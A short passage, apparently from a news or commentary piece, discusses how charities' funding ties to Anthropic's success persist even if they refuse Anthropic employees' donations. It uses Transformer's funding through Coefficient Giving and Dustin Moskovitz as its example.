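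Even refusing all donations from Anthropic employees would not make charities fully independent of Anthropic's success. The publisher of Transformer takes no money from companies that build the most advanced AI, or from their employees, but Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose biggest donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A charity that refused the employees' donations might end up relying on Moskovitz instead, so it needs several large donors whose wealth comes from outside AI.
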